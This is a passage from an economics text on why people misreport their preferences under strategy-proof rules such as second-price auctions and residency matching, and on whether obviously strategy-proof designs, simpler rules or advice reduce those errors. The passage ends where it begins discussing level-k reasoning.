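A strategy-proof rule works as its designer intended only if participants report honestly. Mistakes are also easiest to identify under such rules. Honesty is best whatever the others do, so a researcher who knows what a participant values can recognize a false report as a mistake without knowing what the participant believes about the others. In a first-price auction, by contrast, a low bid may be a sensible response to an odd belief about the competition.

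### Bidding for a prize of known value

In 1987, John Kagel, Ronald Harstad and Dan Levin got around that problem by choosing the values themselves. They had people bid in a laboratory for a virtual prize, told each bidder what it was worth to her in dollars, and paid the winner that value minus the price. Some people bid in second-price sealed-bid auctions and others in ascending auctions, in which the price rises from a low start, bidders quit for good when they choose, and the last one left wins at the current price. The two formats are equivalent in theory, because deciding when to quit is like choosing a bid, and the runner-up's decision sets the price in both.

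Each group played its auction format 30 times, with new random values each time. If everyone had played correctly, the price would always have equalled the second-highest value. Li reports that the two matched in 76% of the ascending auctions and in no more than 20% of the second-price auctions. People in the ascending auctions quickly learned to quit at their values, but prices in the second-price auctions were still far from the second-highest value after 30 rounds. Several later experiments found the same difference.

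These percentages are shares of auctions, not of bidders. One bad bid can move the price, and a bidder with a low value can bid badly without affecting it. So the 20% figure doesn't mean that four in five bidders made a mistake.

### Ranking hospitals

The laboratory bidders played an unfamiliar game for small sums. But applicants in the National Resident Matching Program, the clearinghouse that places US medical graduates in hospital jobs, have months to prepare, plenty of advice and a career at stake.

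Since 1998 the clearinghouse has used a version of *deferred acceptance*. Applicants rank programmes, and programmes rank applicants. The algorithm first sends each applicant to her top choice. Each programme provisionally keeps the applicants it ranked highest, up to its number of places, and rejects the rest. Each rejected applicant then goes to the next programme on her list, where she may displace someone the programme had kept. This continues until no rejected applicant has any programmes left on her list.

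An applicant therefore loses nothing by listing a long shot first. If it rejects her, her second choice considers her just as it would have if she had listed it first. The real algorithm is not perfectly strategy-proof, partly because it handles couples who apply together. But Rees-Jones (2016), in *Suboptimal Behavior in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, cites simulations of five years of matches in which at most nine of the 20,000 to 25,000 applicants in a year could have gained by misstating their preferences.

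Rees-Jones surveyed 579 students from 23 medical schools in 2012, after they had submitted their lists and before they knew the results. About 17% said their list did not show their true preferences. That figure probably overstates how many made a mistake. Only 5% said they had chosen their list strategically, and two people said they had made an error. The remaining 11% gave some other reason, often to do with location or a partner. Economists count such considerations as part of a person's preferences, so many of these applicants may have ranked honestly. But the clearinghouse had repeatedly told students to be truthful, and some who had not been may not have wanted to admit it.

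*An experimental investigation of preference misrepresentation in the residency match* (Rees-Jones and Skowronek, 2018) avoided this ambiguity by having students rank programmes with known dollar values. Shortly after the deadline for the 2017 match, 1,714 students from 25 medical schools took part in a simulated match for money. Each student competed with 49 simulated applicants for places at five programmes, which had ten places each. The top programme paid a $50 gift card and the others paid $25, $15, $10 and $7.50. A student who matched nowhere got $5. Every student had some chance at every programme, so anyone who wanted more money should have listed all five in order of value.

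In the experiment, 23.3% of the students did not list all five programmes in the correct order. Most of them put the programmes in the wrong order, and the others left some out. They earned $18.20 on average, compared with $22.80 for those who listed all five correctly. Their lists don't account for the whole difference. The researchers had randomly assigned each student a test score that affected how the programmes ranked her, and students with low scores had worse prospects and also submitted false lists more often.

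Some students may have been careless because the task was short and the stakes were low. But those who said they had misreported in the real match were more likely to do so in the experiment (33.0% against 22.6%), which suggests that mistakes in the two settings have something in common.

### Turning down a scholarship

In a real market, researchers can identify some mistakes without knowing anyone's tastes if the same programme is listed twice. In 2014, Israel introduced a form of deferred acceptance for graduate programmes in psychology. Some departments listed a programme both with and without a scholarship, because an applicant might prefer programme A to programme B only if A came with a scholarship.

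Suppose an applicant ranks the unfunded place in A directly above the funded one. If A would accept her for the unfunded place, the algorithm never considers her for the funded one. If she swapped the two, she would get the scholarship whenever A was willing to give it to her, and otherwise still get the unfunded place. The swap can only help her, unless she would rather not have the money. Leaving the funded place off the list is an error for the same reason.

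It is hard to see why an applicant wouldn't want the scholarship. The scholarships were prestigious and came with no conditions, and those for master's students ranged from about $2,000 to $23,000 a year. Nobody in the departments saw the lists, so applicants had no reason to appear modest. Emails and letters from the matching system and the departments told applicants that false rankings could only hurt them. Even so, Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer, in *"Strategic" Behavior in a Strategy-Proof Environment*, found the error in 137 (19.5%) of the 704 lists from 2014 and 2015 that included the unfunded version of such a programme. Those 137 lists were about 7% of all lists, since many applicants never ranked a programme of this kind.

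The website displayed a warning when someone ranked only one version of a programme, so carelessness is a less likely explanation for the omissions. A principled objection to scholarships doesn't explain the errors well either, because 24 of the 289 lists with more than one such programme ranked the funded place higher in one programme but not in another.

The scholarship test also misses every applicant who put a safe programme above her favourite. In a telephone survey of 292 applicants in 2015, 59 said they had ranked some programme higher or lower than they liked it, and 41 of them had made no scholarship error. Surveys miss mistakes too, as only 29 of the 53 respondents who had made the scholarship error acknowledged it.

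*Dominated Choices in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment* (Shorrer and Sóvágó, 2023) studied Hungary, where college applicants can rank the same programme with and without a tuition waiver. It found that 11% of applicants gave up a free chance of a waiver. Between 12.3% and 18.7% of these errors changed the result, at an average cost of $6,600, so roughly 1.4% to 2.1% of all applicants lost money. Most of the others who made the error would not have received a waiver anyway. The same is probably true of most of the Israeli errors, since only 60 of the 1,128 places filled in those two years came with funding.

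### Stating a known probability

The quadratic score described earlier rewards honesty only if the participant doesn't mind risk. The *binarized scoring rule* removes this condition by paying in chances of winning a fixed prize. Suppose someone has to state the probability that an urn is red. Her chance of winning the prize equals the fraction of a dollar that the quadratic score would have paid her, so her overall chance is highest when she reports the true probability. All she has to want is a better chance of winning. When the urn is 80% likely to be red, the possible reports include these:

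| Report | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested the rule on students in Pittsburgh. They told each student the probability that the computer had selected a red urn, then asked the student to report that same probability. They told everyone that an accurate report gave the best chance of winning $8. One group also saw the two exact chances of winning for any report they considered. A second group saw these and had a calculator that combined the two chances into one. A third group saw no figures about the incentives. Each group had about 60 students, and each student did the task ten times.

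| Information about incentives | False reports overall | When the true probability was 50% | When it was 20%, 30%, 70% or 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact chances | 41.5% | 24.6% | 52.8% |
| Exact chances and calculator | 32.5% | 21.6% | 39.8% |
| No figures | 21.7% | 23.7% | 20.3% |

Explaining the incentives in detail nearly doubled the number of false reports. Many of the additional false reports were too close to 50%. Another group saw no figures at first but learned after each round what chance their report had earned them. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

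The payoff table suggests why. Reporting 70% instead of 80% lowers the overall chance of winning by only one percentage point, but it raises the chance of winning if the urn is blue from 36% to 51%. One participant stayed at 50% "because you get a 75 percent chance of getting the $8 anyways". The calculator helped, so some people probably failed to combine the two chances correctly. Others may have preferred a similar chance in both cases, and for them a report of 50% would not be a mistake. Danz and colleagues also offered the same gambles to another group without asking for a probability, and most participants did not choose the one with the best overall chance. So even if the instructions were perfectly clear, many people would not want to maximize their overall chance of winning, which the rule relies on.

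The bias can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known 2007 experiment by Muriel Niederle and Vesterlund in which men entered competitions more often than women, partly because they were more confident of winning. The researchers found the same gap in confidence when participants saw no figures about the scoring rule, but the gap disappeared from reported beliefs when participants saw the figures, although men still competed more.

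A replication report on the study confirmed the pull towards the centre, but it only checked the analysis of the original data. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson review other tests in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2024) and conclude that the most popular methods of eliciting beliefs discourage honest reports.

### Why people misreport

Li attributes the difference between the two auction formats to people's failure to reason case by case, which also tempts the $40 bidder to offer $50 in a sealed bid. In an ascending auction that has reached $30, she only has to notice that staying in until $40 can't leave her worse off than quitting now. If Li is right, letting people bid as the price rises should remove most of the errors.

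In *Why people fail to see their dominant strategy in strategy-proof auctions*, Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch tested this by turning one format into the other in steps. First, people submitted sealed bids and then watched a price clock rise. Next, they bid as the clock rose. Finally, they also saw when rivals dropped out. Watching the clock and seeing rivals drop out both had highly significant effects on bids, but switching to bidding on the clock had no significant effect. From a further analysis, the researchers conclude that people soon see that bidding below their value is a bad idea, but don't see that bidding above it is too. In their view, people don't look for a dominant strategy and have to discover it through feedback.

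This challenges the simplest version of Li's explanation, but not the idea that contingent reasoning is difficult. It may also explain why overbidding lasts so long. In most rounds, a bid of $50 gives the $40 bidder the same result as a bid of $40, so she sees no sign of a mistake. Applicants to medical or psychology programmes have even less to learn from, because most submit only one or two real lists in their lives.

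Participants might also misreport because they distrust the organiser, but this can explain few of the false lists in the residency experiment. Rees-Jones and Skowronek found that 97.3% of the students trusted the clearinghouse to run the algorithm honestly. Even if the other 2.7% had all misreported out of distrust, they would account for only about one in nine of the false lists. The 63.4% of students who didn't trust other applicants to rank truthfully were no more likely than the rest to submit a false list. Distrust could matter more where the organiser has a worse reputation or a stake in the result, as a seller does in an auction.

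There is better evidence that people misread the rules. They seem to think that ranking a programme higher improves their chances of getting in. It does in some other matching systems, including one formerly used in Boston's schools, in which a school fills its places with those who rank it first before it considers anyone else. After the 2014 match in Israel, 18% of the applicants in one survey said there was a strategic advantage in ranking programmes higher if they were more likely to get into them, even though the question included a statement that there wasn't. Most of them couldn't explain the advantage. Schnapp, Ulrich and colleagues (2020), in *Misunderstanding the Match*, asked third-year students at one US medical school what would influence their lists, and 63% said that their own perceived competitiveness would matter at least moderately. These students hadn't yet submitted a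 list, and 63% is far above the error rates researchers find in actual choices, so some of them probably changed their minds or thought the question was about where to apply.

Outside information can have the same effect. *Ethical violations and discriminatory behavior in the MedPhys Match* reports that about 10% of surveyed applicants for medical physics residencies had heard from at least one programme that they would not match there. Around three quarters of these said it affected how they ranked programmes. Moving the programme down the list did no harm if what it told the applicant was true, but if that was false or the programme later changed its mind, the applicant may have given up a place she wanted.

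*Loss aversion* would make some apparent errors rational. Someone is loss-averse if a loss hurts her more than an equal gain pleases her, and she may count getting less than she expected as a loss. Suppose an applicant is sure of an unfunded place and has a 10% chance of a $10,000 scholarship if she ranks it first. That chance is worth $1,000 on average, so if she ranks the scholarship first, she expects $1,000. She then has a 90% chance of getting $1,000 less than she expected and a 10% chance of getting $9,000 more. The losses and gains each average $900. If losses weigh three times as much as gains, the losses outweigh the gains by the equivalent of $1,800, which is more than the $1,000 the chance is worth in money. She does better to leave the scholarship off her list, because then she doesn't expect it and can't be disappointed.

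With an 80% chance of the scholarship, the same applicant should rank it first, because the money is then worth $8,000 on average and the feelings reduce that by only $3,200. She should also rank it first with a 10% chance if losses weigh only twice as much as gains. So loss aversion predicts false lists from people who have strong feelings about disappointment and poor chances. Deferred acceptance is not strategy-proof for such people, as Rees-Jones and Skowronek point out, so a false list isn't a mistake by their own values.

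The evidence fits part of this prediction. In their working paper on "obvious mistakes", Shorrer and Sóvágó report that the error rate quadrupled when a Hungarian reform made tuition waivers harder to get in some programmes. But an applicant who is indifferent to disappointment might also neglect a waiver she thinks is out of reach, because the error probably won't cost her anything. To test the role of expectations directly, Rees-Jones and Skowronek asked a random half of their participants to name the programme they expected to match with, and reminded them of it before they submitted their lists. This had no detectable effect. However, the prompt was mild and the prize was a gift card, so the result may not hold for disappointment over a career.

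Loss aversion also doesn't explain why many Israeli applicants said they were trying to raise their chances of admission. Misreading the rules is the better explanation for people who give that reason, though loss aversion may well account for some of the scholarship errors.

### Who errs and who bears the cost

People with weaker prospects make more of these errors. In Israel, applicants whom no programme would accept were twice as likely as others to make the scholarship error. In the residency experiment, the rate of false lists was 28.6% among students whose assigned scores were in the second-lowest tenth and 14.0% among those in the second-highest tenth. Because the researchers assigned the scores at random, ability can't explain this difference. Ability also matters, since students who did better on a reasoning test submitted fewer false lists.

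Hassidim and colleagues reanalysed one of Li's laboratory experiments, in which participants received prizes in order of priority, and found that participants' prospects had a stronger effect. They estimated that the same person was about three times as likely to submit a false list after a signal of the lowest priority as after a signal of the highest. False lists were associated with an average loss of about a third of average earnings.

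Strong candidates err less often but lose more when they do. In the residency experiment, the gap in earnings between honest and false lists was largest for students with high assigned scores, because they could have matched with the best programmes. Overconfident students did better than others with similar abilities, perhaps because they thought they had a good chance at the top programme and so listed it first. Students who had read the clearinghouse's advice also did better. The evidence on gender is mixed. Women were eight percentage points more likely than men to submit a false list in the experiment, but in the 2012 survey more men than women said they had ranked strategically (7% against 4%).

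In a match, one applicant's mistake often leaves a better place for someone else. The 2017 version of the Hungarian working paper found that costly errors moved tuition waivers from richer students to poorer ones. The errors also increased the number of students who went to college, since many who gave up a waiver enrolled anyway and paid tuition, leaving the waiver for another applicant.

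## Can simpler rules prevent mistakes?

An organiser who wants honest reports can try to choose rules that make it easier to see that honesty is the best choice. Laboratory bidders made far fewer mistakes in the ascending auction than in the theoretically equivalent sealed-bid auction, which suggests that this is possible. To look for other such rules, economists first had to define what makes a best choice easy to recognise. They have proposed several definitions, because people find more than one kind of reasoning hard.

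### Comparing the worst case with the best case

Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, dealt with the difficulty of thinking case by case about what other people might do. His definition compares complete plans, each of which fixes what a participant does in every situation she might face. Let *S* be her honest plan and *S′* any other plan, and follow the two until they first require different actions. *S* is *obviously dominant* if, at every such point and for every *S′*,

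sup *uᵢ*(*h*, *S′*, *S₋ᵢ*) ≤ inf *uᵢ*(*h*, *S*, *S₋ᵢ*).

Here *h* is what has happened so far and *S₋ᵢ* is what the others plan to do. The left side is the highest payoff *S′* could still give her, and the right side is the lowest payoff *S* could still give her. Both cover everything she cannot rule out at that point, including chance events. A mechanism is *obviously strategy-proof* if the honest plan is obviously dominant for every participant, whatever her type.

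The ascending auction passes this test for the bidder who values the object at $40, and the second-price auction fails it.

| Situation | Honest choice | Worst result of honesty | Alternative | Best result of the alternative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clock at $30 | stay in until the price passes $40 | gains nothing | quit now | gains nothing |
| Clock at $41 | quit | gains nothing | stay in | gains nothing |
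| Sealed bid | bid $40 | gains nothing | bid $50 | gains almost $40 |

Once the clock shows $41, she would lose money by winning, so the best she can hope for by staying in is that someone else wins.

In the sealed-bid auction, the worst case for a bid of $40 is that a rival bids more, and the best case for a bid of $50 is that nobody else bids more than a few cents. These cases involve different rivals. Against any given rival, a bid of $50 never does better than a bid of $40, but the bidder can see this only by comparing the two bids against one rival at a time.

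If the worst result of one plan is at least as good as the best result of another, the first plan is at least as good in every case, so every obviously strategy-proof mechanism is also strategy-proof. Such mechanisms also resist some collusion. Suppose a group departs from honest play and every member gains. Then the first member to depart could gain by departing at that point, which obvious dominance rules out. An obviously strategy-proof mechanism therefore prevents the kind of collusion that let Ben and Cara avoid their VCG payments, as long as the members of a group can't pay one another afterwards.

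### What participants must understand and whom they must trust

Li also showed which reasoning his definition makes unnecessary. Suppose a player ranks four outcomes A, B, C and D, from best to worst. She chooses left or right without seeing whether her rival chooses up or down.

| | Game 1, rival up | Game 1, rival down | Game 2, rival up | Game 2, rival down |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She chooses left | A | C | A | C |
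| She chooses right | B | D | D | B |

In both games, left leads to A or C and right leads to B or D. Left is dominant in game 1, but in game 2 the player should choose right if her rival chooses down. If she knows only which outcomes each choice might lead to, she can't tell the games apart, so she can't be sure that left is best. Li calls such games indistinguishable to her. He proved that a strategy is obviously dominant if and only if it is dominant in every game that is indistinguishable from the real one.

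A bidder with this limited understanding can't distinguish a second-price auction from a third-price auction. In both, she either wins and pays at most her bid, or gets nothing. Bidding above her value can make sense in a third-price auction, so she has no firm reason to bid exactly $40.

Li's other characterisation concerns trust in the organiser. A bidder in a sealed-bid auction sees only her own bid and the result. If the seller announces that she has won at $39, she can't tell whether anyone else bid $39. If she suspects that the seller will invent a rival bid just below hers, she expects to pay roughly what she bids and should offer less than $40. A seller who uses a clock can also invent rivals, and the bidder may pay more as a result. But her best plan is still to stay in until the price passes $40, provided that the price never falls and she pays only what the clock shows when she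 wins.

Li imagined a planner who communicates with each participant privately and can make a binding promise to a participant only if that participant could detect a breach. He proved that such a planner can carry out a social choice function if and only if some obviously strategy-proof mechanism implements it. The result matters for online auctions, where a bidder may not know whether the other bidders exist.

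### Clocks for bidders and television stations

The revelation principle doesn't help a designer find these mechanisms. If she converts the ascending auction into a mechanism in which all bidders report their values, she gets the second-price auction, where honesty is no longer obviously dominant, so she has to search among games that take place over time.

Li showed that when each participant either gets something or doesn't, and money can change hands, every obviously strategy-proof mechanism is essentially a *personal-clock auction*. Each participant repeatedly chooses between quitting, which has a fixed result for her, and a tentative deal whose price can only get worse for her, rising if she is buying and falling if she is selling. The clock is personal because prices may differ between participants, and one person's price may depend on what the others have done. If prices could improve,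 a bidder who quit at $45 might miss a chance to buy at $20, so quitting would not be obviously right.

*Online Appendix for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2019) corrects an error in this theorem. In some cases where a participant has several ways of staying in, the original definition required that one of them secure the deal immediately, but she only needs to be able to secure it through a series of choices. The correction doesn't change which social choice functions personal-clock auctions can implement.

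The US Federal Communications Commission used such a clock when it auctioned $19.8 billion of radio spectrum rights in 2017. To free spectrum for wireless internet, it paid television stations to give up their broadcast rights and used a reverse auction to decide which stations to pay and how much. In Li's outline of the procedure, the Commission made each station an opening offer. A station that quit stayed on the air and received nothing. If a station continued, the Commission either bought its rights at the current price or made a lower offer.

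Suppose a station's rights are worth $10 million to its owner and the current offer is $12 million. If she continues and plans to quit once the offer drops below $10 million, she will either sell for at least $10 million or keep her rights. Quitting now would only let her keep them, so continuing can't be worse. Once the offer is below $10 million, selling would leave her worse off, so she should quit.

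The Commission's side of the auction was much harder. The stations that stayed on the air had to fit into the remaining channels without interfering with one another. Checking this meant solving a problem with up to 3,000 stations and 2.7 million pairs that could not share a channel. The Commission used advanced algorithms, and most owners lacked the computing power to check its work. But an owner could tell when she should quit without knowing how the Commission set its offers or when it would close a sale.

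### When no obvious rule exists

Obviously strategy-proof rules cannot achieve some goals that strategy-proof rules can. Suppose several people each own a house and want to swap without using money. In the *Top Trading Cycles* procedure, everyone points to the owner of the house she likes best. Whenever the pointing forms a loop, the people in it trade and leave, and the rest point again. This procedure is strategy-proof, but Li proved that with three or more people, no obviously strategy-proof mechanism can always produce the same trades.

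His proof uses three owners, Ann, Ben and Cara, each of whom prefers both of the other houses to their own. One of them must be the first to reveal which of the two they prefer. Suppose it is Ann, and she prefers Ben's house. If she says so, Ben and Cara may want each other's houses, which would leave Ann with her own. If she falsely says she prefers Cara's house, she might get it, because Cara may want hers. The best result of lying is therefore better than the worst result of honesty. The same argument applies if Ben or Cara goes first.

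Itai Ashlagi and Yannai Gonczarowski found a similar limit for deferred acceptance, the procedure used to match medical graduates to hospitals. According to Li's summary of their result, for some school priorities, no obviously strategy-proof mechanism gives the same matches as deferred acceptance. Such a mechanism does exist if every school ranks the applicants in the same order, since applicants can then choose places in that order. But hospitals may disagree about who the best applicants are, so a residency match can't rely on this solution.

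A designer may instead accept a worse outcome in return for simplicity. When she sells several objects that are substitutes, and buyers' preferences are statistically independent, she can always achieve at least half of the best possible expected welfare with an obviously strategy-proof mechanism in which she posts prices and buyers choose in turn. This is a worst-case guarantee, so the actual loss may be much smaller.

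### Looking ahead

A game can be hard to play well even when it has an obviously dominant strategy. In a chess position where White can force a win, a plan that does so is obviously dominant, because its worst result is a win and no other plan can do better. Yet real players often miss such plans, even in positions where computers have found them, because they have to work out a long series of their own future moves, which Li's definition assumes they can do.

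Marek Pycia and Peter Troyan addressed this in 2023 by assuming that a participant may foresee only some of her own future moves. In Li's account, at each point she plans only the moves she can foresee. When she works out the plan's best and worst results, she treats her own moves beyond the plan as unpredictable, just like other people's. If she can foresee all her moves, the test is the same as obvious dominance.

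The strictest version assumes a participant can foresee only the move she is about to make. A shop with fixed prices passes this test because the customer makes a single choice. The ascending auction fails because a bidder who stays in at $30, without knowing what she will do next, might end up winning at $60.

A mechanism is *one-step simple* if participants need to plan only one move ahead. The ascending auction is one-step simple. When the price is $30, the bidder who values the item at $40 can plan to stay in now and quit at $31. She might win at $30 and gain $10, and otherwise she gains nothing, so this plan is at least as good as quitting immediately. At $31 she replaces it with a plan to stay in and quit at $32. She keeps revising her plan this way and stays in until the price reaches $40. Pycia and Troyan found that some obviously strategy-proof mechanisms for allocating objects without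 money require planning far ahead, and that one-step simplicity rules out the counterintuitive ones.

### Beliefs about beliefs

Many goals have no attractive strategy-proof rule, so some useful mechanisms require participants to think about one another. How hard this is depends on the mechanism. In the trading game described earlier, a buyer and a seller name prices at the same time and trade at the midpoint. The seller wants to ask for slightly less than the buyer will offer, so she has to guess his offer. His offer depends on what he thinks she will ask, which depends on what he thinks the object is worth to her and what he thinks she believes about him, and so on with no natural stopping point.

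The buyer's and seller's reasoning about each other stops quickly if any trade happens at the seller's asking price. The buyer's offer then affects only whether they trade, so he should offer exactly what the object is worth to him. Knowing this, the seller only has to consider how much he might value it. If the object is worth $40 to her and she thinks his value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, she should ask for $70.

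*Strategically Simple Mechanisms* (Börgers and Li, 2018) defines simplicity by what a participant has to believe about the others. (This is Jiangtao Li, not Shengwu Li, who proposed obvious strategy-proofness.) A strategy is *undominated* if no other strategy is always at least as good and sometimes better. A mechanism is *strategically simple* if every participant, given what she believes about the others' preferences, has a strategy that is best against any undominated strategies they might use. She has to believe that the others won't choose dominated strategies, but she doesn't need to know what they believe. Every strategy-proof mechanism is strategically simple, because a dominant strategy is best whatever anyone else does.

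When two people trade without a subsidy, a strategy-proof mechanism in which neither can lose by taking part must use a price that doesn't depend on their reports. Börgers and Li suggest setting a maximum price instead. The seller can lower the price or refuse to trade, and the buyer then accepts or declines. Suppose the maximum is $50, the object is worth $10 to the seller, and she believes the buyer's value is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $60. She will ask for $35, and a buyer who values the object at $40 will accept, though he would have refused a fixed price of $50.

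This flexibility helps only if the seller knows something the designer doesn't. If she thinks the buyer's value is spread evenly between $0 and $100, she never wants to charge less than $50, and the result is the same as with a fixed price. Börgers and Li also proved that every strategically simple mechanism for two-person trade has this form, with one person proposing terms from a permitted set and the other accepting or rejecting them.

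Their definition also allows more voting rules than strategy-proofness does. Suppose a chairperson chooses two options from a longer list, and a committee then decides between them by majority vote. Each member does best by voting for the option they prefer. The chairperson has no dominant strategy, because the best pair for her to choose depends on how she thinks the members will vote. But she needs to know only their preferences, not what they think about her or one another. With two voters and three options, one strategically simple rule treats both voters equally, which no strategy-proof rule does in that setting.

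### Do people make fewer mistakes?

Li tested his definition on 144 people at Ohio State University, in groups of four. He compared three pairs of mechanisms. In each pair, both would lead to the same outcome if everyone played correctly, but only one was obviously strategy-proof.

One pair was the second-price and ascending auctions. Another added an unfamiliar rule to both, in case people did better in ascending auctions only because they had seen them before. In the ascending version, once only one bidder remained, the price rose by a random amount of up to $3, and she won only if she stayed in until it stopped. The sealed-bid version added the same random amount to the second-highest bid. In the third pair, the groups shared out four money prizes. Participants either submitted ranked lists, which a computer processed in order of priority, or took turns picking from the remaining prizes.

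| | Rounds | Sealed bids or lists | Clock or taking turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average price error, standard auction | 1–5 | $8.04 | $3.19 |
| | 6–10 | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| Average price error, auction with random amount | 1–5 | $3.99 | $1.83 |
| | 6–10 | $3.69 | $1.29 |
| Games in which the prizes went to the wrong people | 1–5 | 43.3% | 7.8% |
| | 6–10 | 28.9% | 6.7% |

The price error is the difference between the second-highest bid and the second-highest value. In the standard sealed-bid auctions, the errors were large compared with the roughly $4 that the winner would have earned under correct play. Over all ten rounds, 93% of the prize games ended correctly when people took turns, compared with 64% when they submitted lists. To make a list, people only had to rank four sums of money that they could see, yet 29% of the lists contained a mistake.

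Low stakes don't explain the difference. Li repeated the prize game with 404 people who played only once, for prizes up to twelve times as large, and 40% of the games with lists went wrong, compared with 8% of those with turns. Misjudging rivals isn't a good explanation either, because honesty was the best choice whatever the rivals did. Loss aversion might explain some of the difference, as Li acknowledges. A participant who fears missing the top prize may prefer not to list it first, but she has no such reason to pass it up when she can take it on her turn.

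These experiments changed several things at once. Bidders in a clock auction also watch the price rise and see their rivals leave, but obvious strategy-proofness requires neither. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch separated these features in the stepwise experiment described earlier. Between 66 and 72 people in Berlin played each of five formats, and the results for the two standard formats closely matched Li's.

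After the first three rounds, about half of the improvement from sealed bids to the ordinary ascending auction came from letting bidders watch a clock carry out their sealed bids. Almost 40% came from letting them see rivals drop out during live bidding. Only 12% came from bidding live, which was not a statistically significant effect, although it is the one change that makes honest bidding obviously dominant. With sealed bids and no clock, about 40% of bids eventually exceeded the bidder's value by more than a euro, compared with less than 20% in every other format.

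In the first round, people who bid live on a clock made significantly smaller errors than those who submitted sealed bids, but people who had watched a clock carry out their sealed bids caught up within a round or two. When the random amount was added, live bidding had no advantage even at first, though by then everyone had taken part in ten ordinary auctions. An organiser of frequent auctions could therefore keep sealed bids and show the result on a clock, which is easier than getting every bidder online at the same time. Showing the clock would do little for someone who takes part only once, like a medical graduate, because she would see it only after choosing. Li's one-round experiment is better evidence about such people, and it strongly favours taking turns.

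Another test found no benefit from obvious strategy-proofness. Brown, Stephenson and Velez (2024), in *Testing the simplicity of strategy-proof mechanisms*, had pairs of people divide 20 units of a good. Each person had an ideal amount and lost money for every unit above or below it. Two teaching assistants sharing 20 hours of tutoring face a similar problem. Under the rule the researchers wanted to implement, if one wants 17 hours and the other wants 5, they get 15 and 5. If both want more than 10, they get 10 each.

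When both people reported their ideals at the same time, they reached the right division about half the time. A version that was both obviously strategy-proof and one-step simple did no better. It started at 10 units each and moved one unit at a time in the directions they had asked for until one of them stopped it. Letting the second person see the first person's report before choosing helped modestly, even though the first person then had no dominant strategy. The most successful version kept the simultaneous reports but showed both people's tentative choices and the resulting division until time ran out.

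Brown and colleagues found that people using the clock version chose correctly at individual steps more often than people in any other version, but they had to do so several times. Someone who is right 95% of the time at each of five steps gets all five right only 77% of the time. More errors were also harmless in the simple reporting version. If the assistant who wants 17 hours reports 20, she still gets 15, but if she stops the clock at 12, both assistants end up further from their ideals.

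Unlike bidders in most auctions, participants in the experiment knew each other's ideals, so they could often guess a good reply without finding a dominant strategy. Only 24 of the 160 participants used the version with tentative choices, and the clock sessions took place in 2021, almost four years after the others. Still, the results give good reason not to assume that a rule with many easy decisions is safer than one with a single harder decision.

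### Explaining the rules better

An organiser can also keep the rules and explain them differently. This is the only option when no obviously strategy-proof version exists, and it is much cheaper than running a live auction.

One approach is to describe the mechanism so that participants can see for themselves why honesty is best. Gonczarowski, Ori Heffetz and Clayton Thomas studied such descriptions in a 2023 working paper. They first explain how other people's reports determine a participant's options, and then that she gets whichever option her own report ranks highest. In a second-price auction, the organiser could tell the $40 bidder that the others' bids set a price, and that she will buy at that price if her bid is higher. In a match, he could tell an applicant that the other lists determine which programmes are available to her, and that she will get the one she ranked highest. In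 both cases, she can see that misreporting can't improve her options and can only cause the mechanism to choose the wrong one. For deferred acceptance, though, this description leaves out the complicated part, which is how the algorithm finds the available programmes.

A simpler approach is to tell people that honesty is best. Masuda, Mikami and colleagues (2022), in *The net effect of advice on strategy-proof mechanisms*, tested this at Osaka University with auctions in which three people bid for two identical objects. Some participants bid in a Vickrey auction, which extends the second-price rule to several objects, and others in a pay-your-bid auction, in which honest bidding earns nothing. After explaining the rules and quizzing everyone on them, the researchers told some participants that they could maximise their earnings by bidding their true valuations, whatever others bid, and asked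 them to consider whether this advice was true.

| | Honest bids without advice | Honest bids with advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vickrey auction, everyone | 20.6% | 46.9% |
| Vickrey auction, perfect quiz score | 21.1% | 52.3% |
| Vickrey auction, imperfect quiz score | 19.8% | 36.1% |
| Pay-your-bid auction, everyone | 5.8% | 8.3% |

Without advice, people who had answered every question about the rules correctly were hardly more honest than the rest. They knew how the auction worked but had not figured out what to do. Advice helped them most, perhaps because they could check that it was right.

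Masuda and colleagues included the pay-your-bid auction to measure how many people would follow advice merely to please the researchers. The advice was false in that auction and raised honest bidding by only 2.5 percentage points, compared with 26.3 points in the Vickrey auction. They attribute the 23.8-point difference to better understanding, which probably overstates the effect of understanding. People can easily see that paying their full value leaves no profit, so they had a reason to reject the advice in the pay-your-bid auction that they didn't have in the Vickrey auction. Some of those who followed it in the Vickrey auction may have obeyed without understanding why it was correct. An organiser who only wants honest bids may not mind, as long as participants have good reason to trust her.

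The advice worked quickly, but its effect didn't grow over the 25 rounds, and more than half of the bids were still false. The advice also made little difference to who got the objects. Without advice, the winners' total value was already 96.7% of the highest possible total, and it rose to 97.7% with advice. Many false bids either didn't change the result or gave an object to someone who valued it almost as much as the rightful winner did.

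Explaining a mechanism in more detail can make honest reports less common. Masuda and colleagues report that Pablo Guillen and Rustamdjan Hakimov found more honest reports in a matching experiment when they announced that the mechanism was strategy-proof, but fewer when they explained in detail how it worked. Danz and colleagues similarly found that exact figures about a scoring rule led to more false reports. Outside the laboratory, the Israeli psychology match gave applicants a nontechnical lecture showing that its mechanism was strategy-proof, but some of them still made the scholarship error.

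## What changes when the designer predicts the mistakes?

A designer who can't prevent mistakes may still be able to predict them. If she knows that traders ask for too much or that customers forget to cancel, she can choose rules that give good results when people make those mistakes. To do this, she needs a model that predicts mistakes even under rules nobody has tried yet.

### Thinking one or two steps ahead

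In *level-k reasoning*, each participant thinks the others reason one step less than she does. A level-0 participant follows some fixed, unthinking behaviour, such as choosing at random. A level-1 participant makes the best reply to level 0, a level-2 participant makes the best reply to level 1, and so on. Level 0 is mainly something other participants imagine. Crawford (2015), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading*, reports that experiments find few or no level-0 people, and that most people are at levels 1 and 2. People at these levels understand the rules and choose sensibly given their beliefs about what others will do, but those beliefs are wrong.
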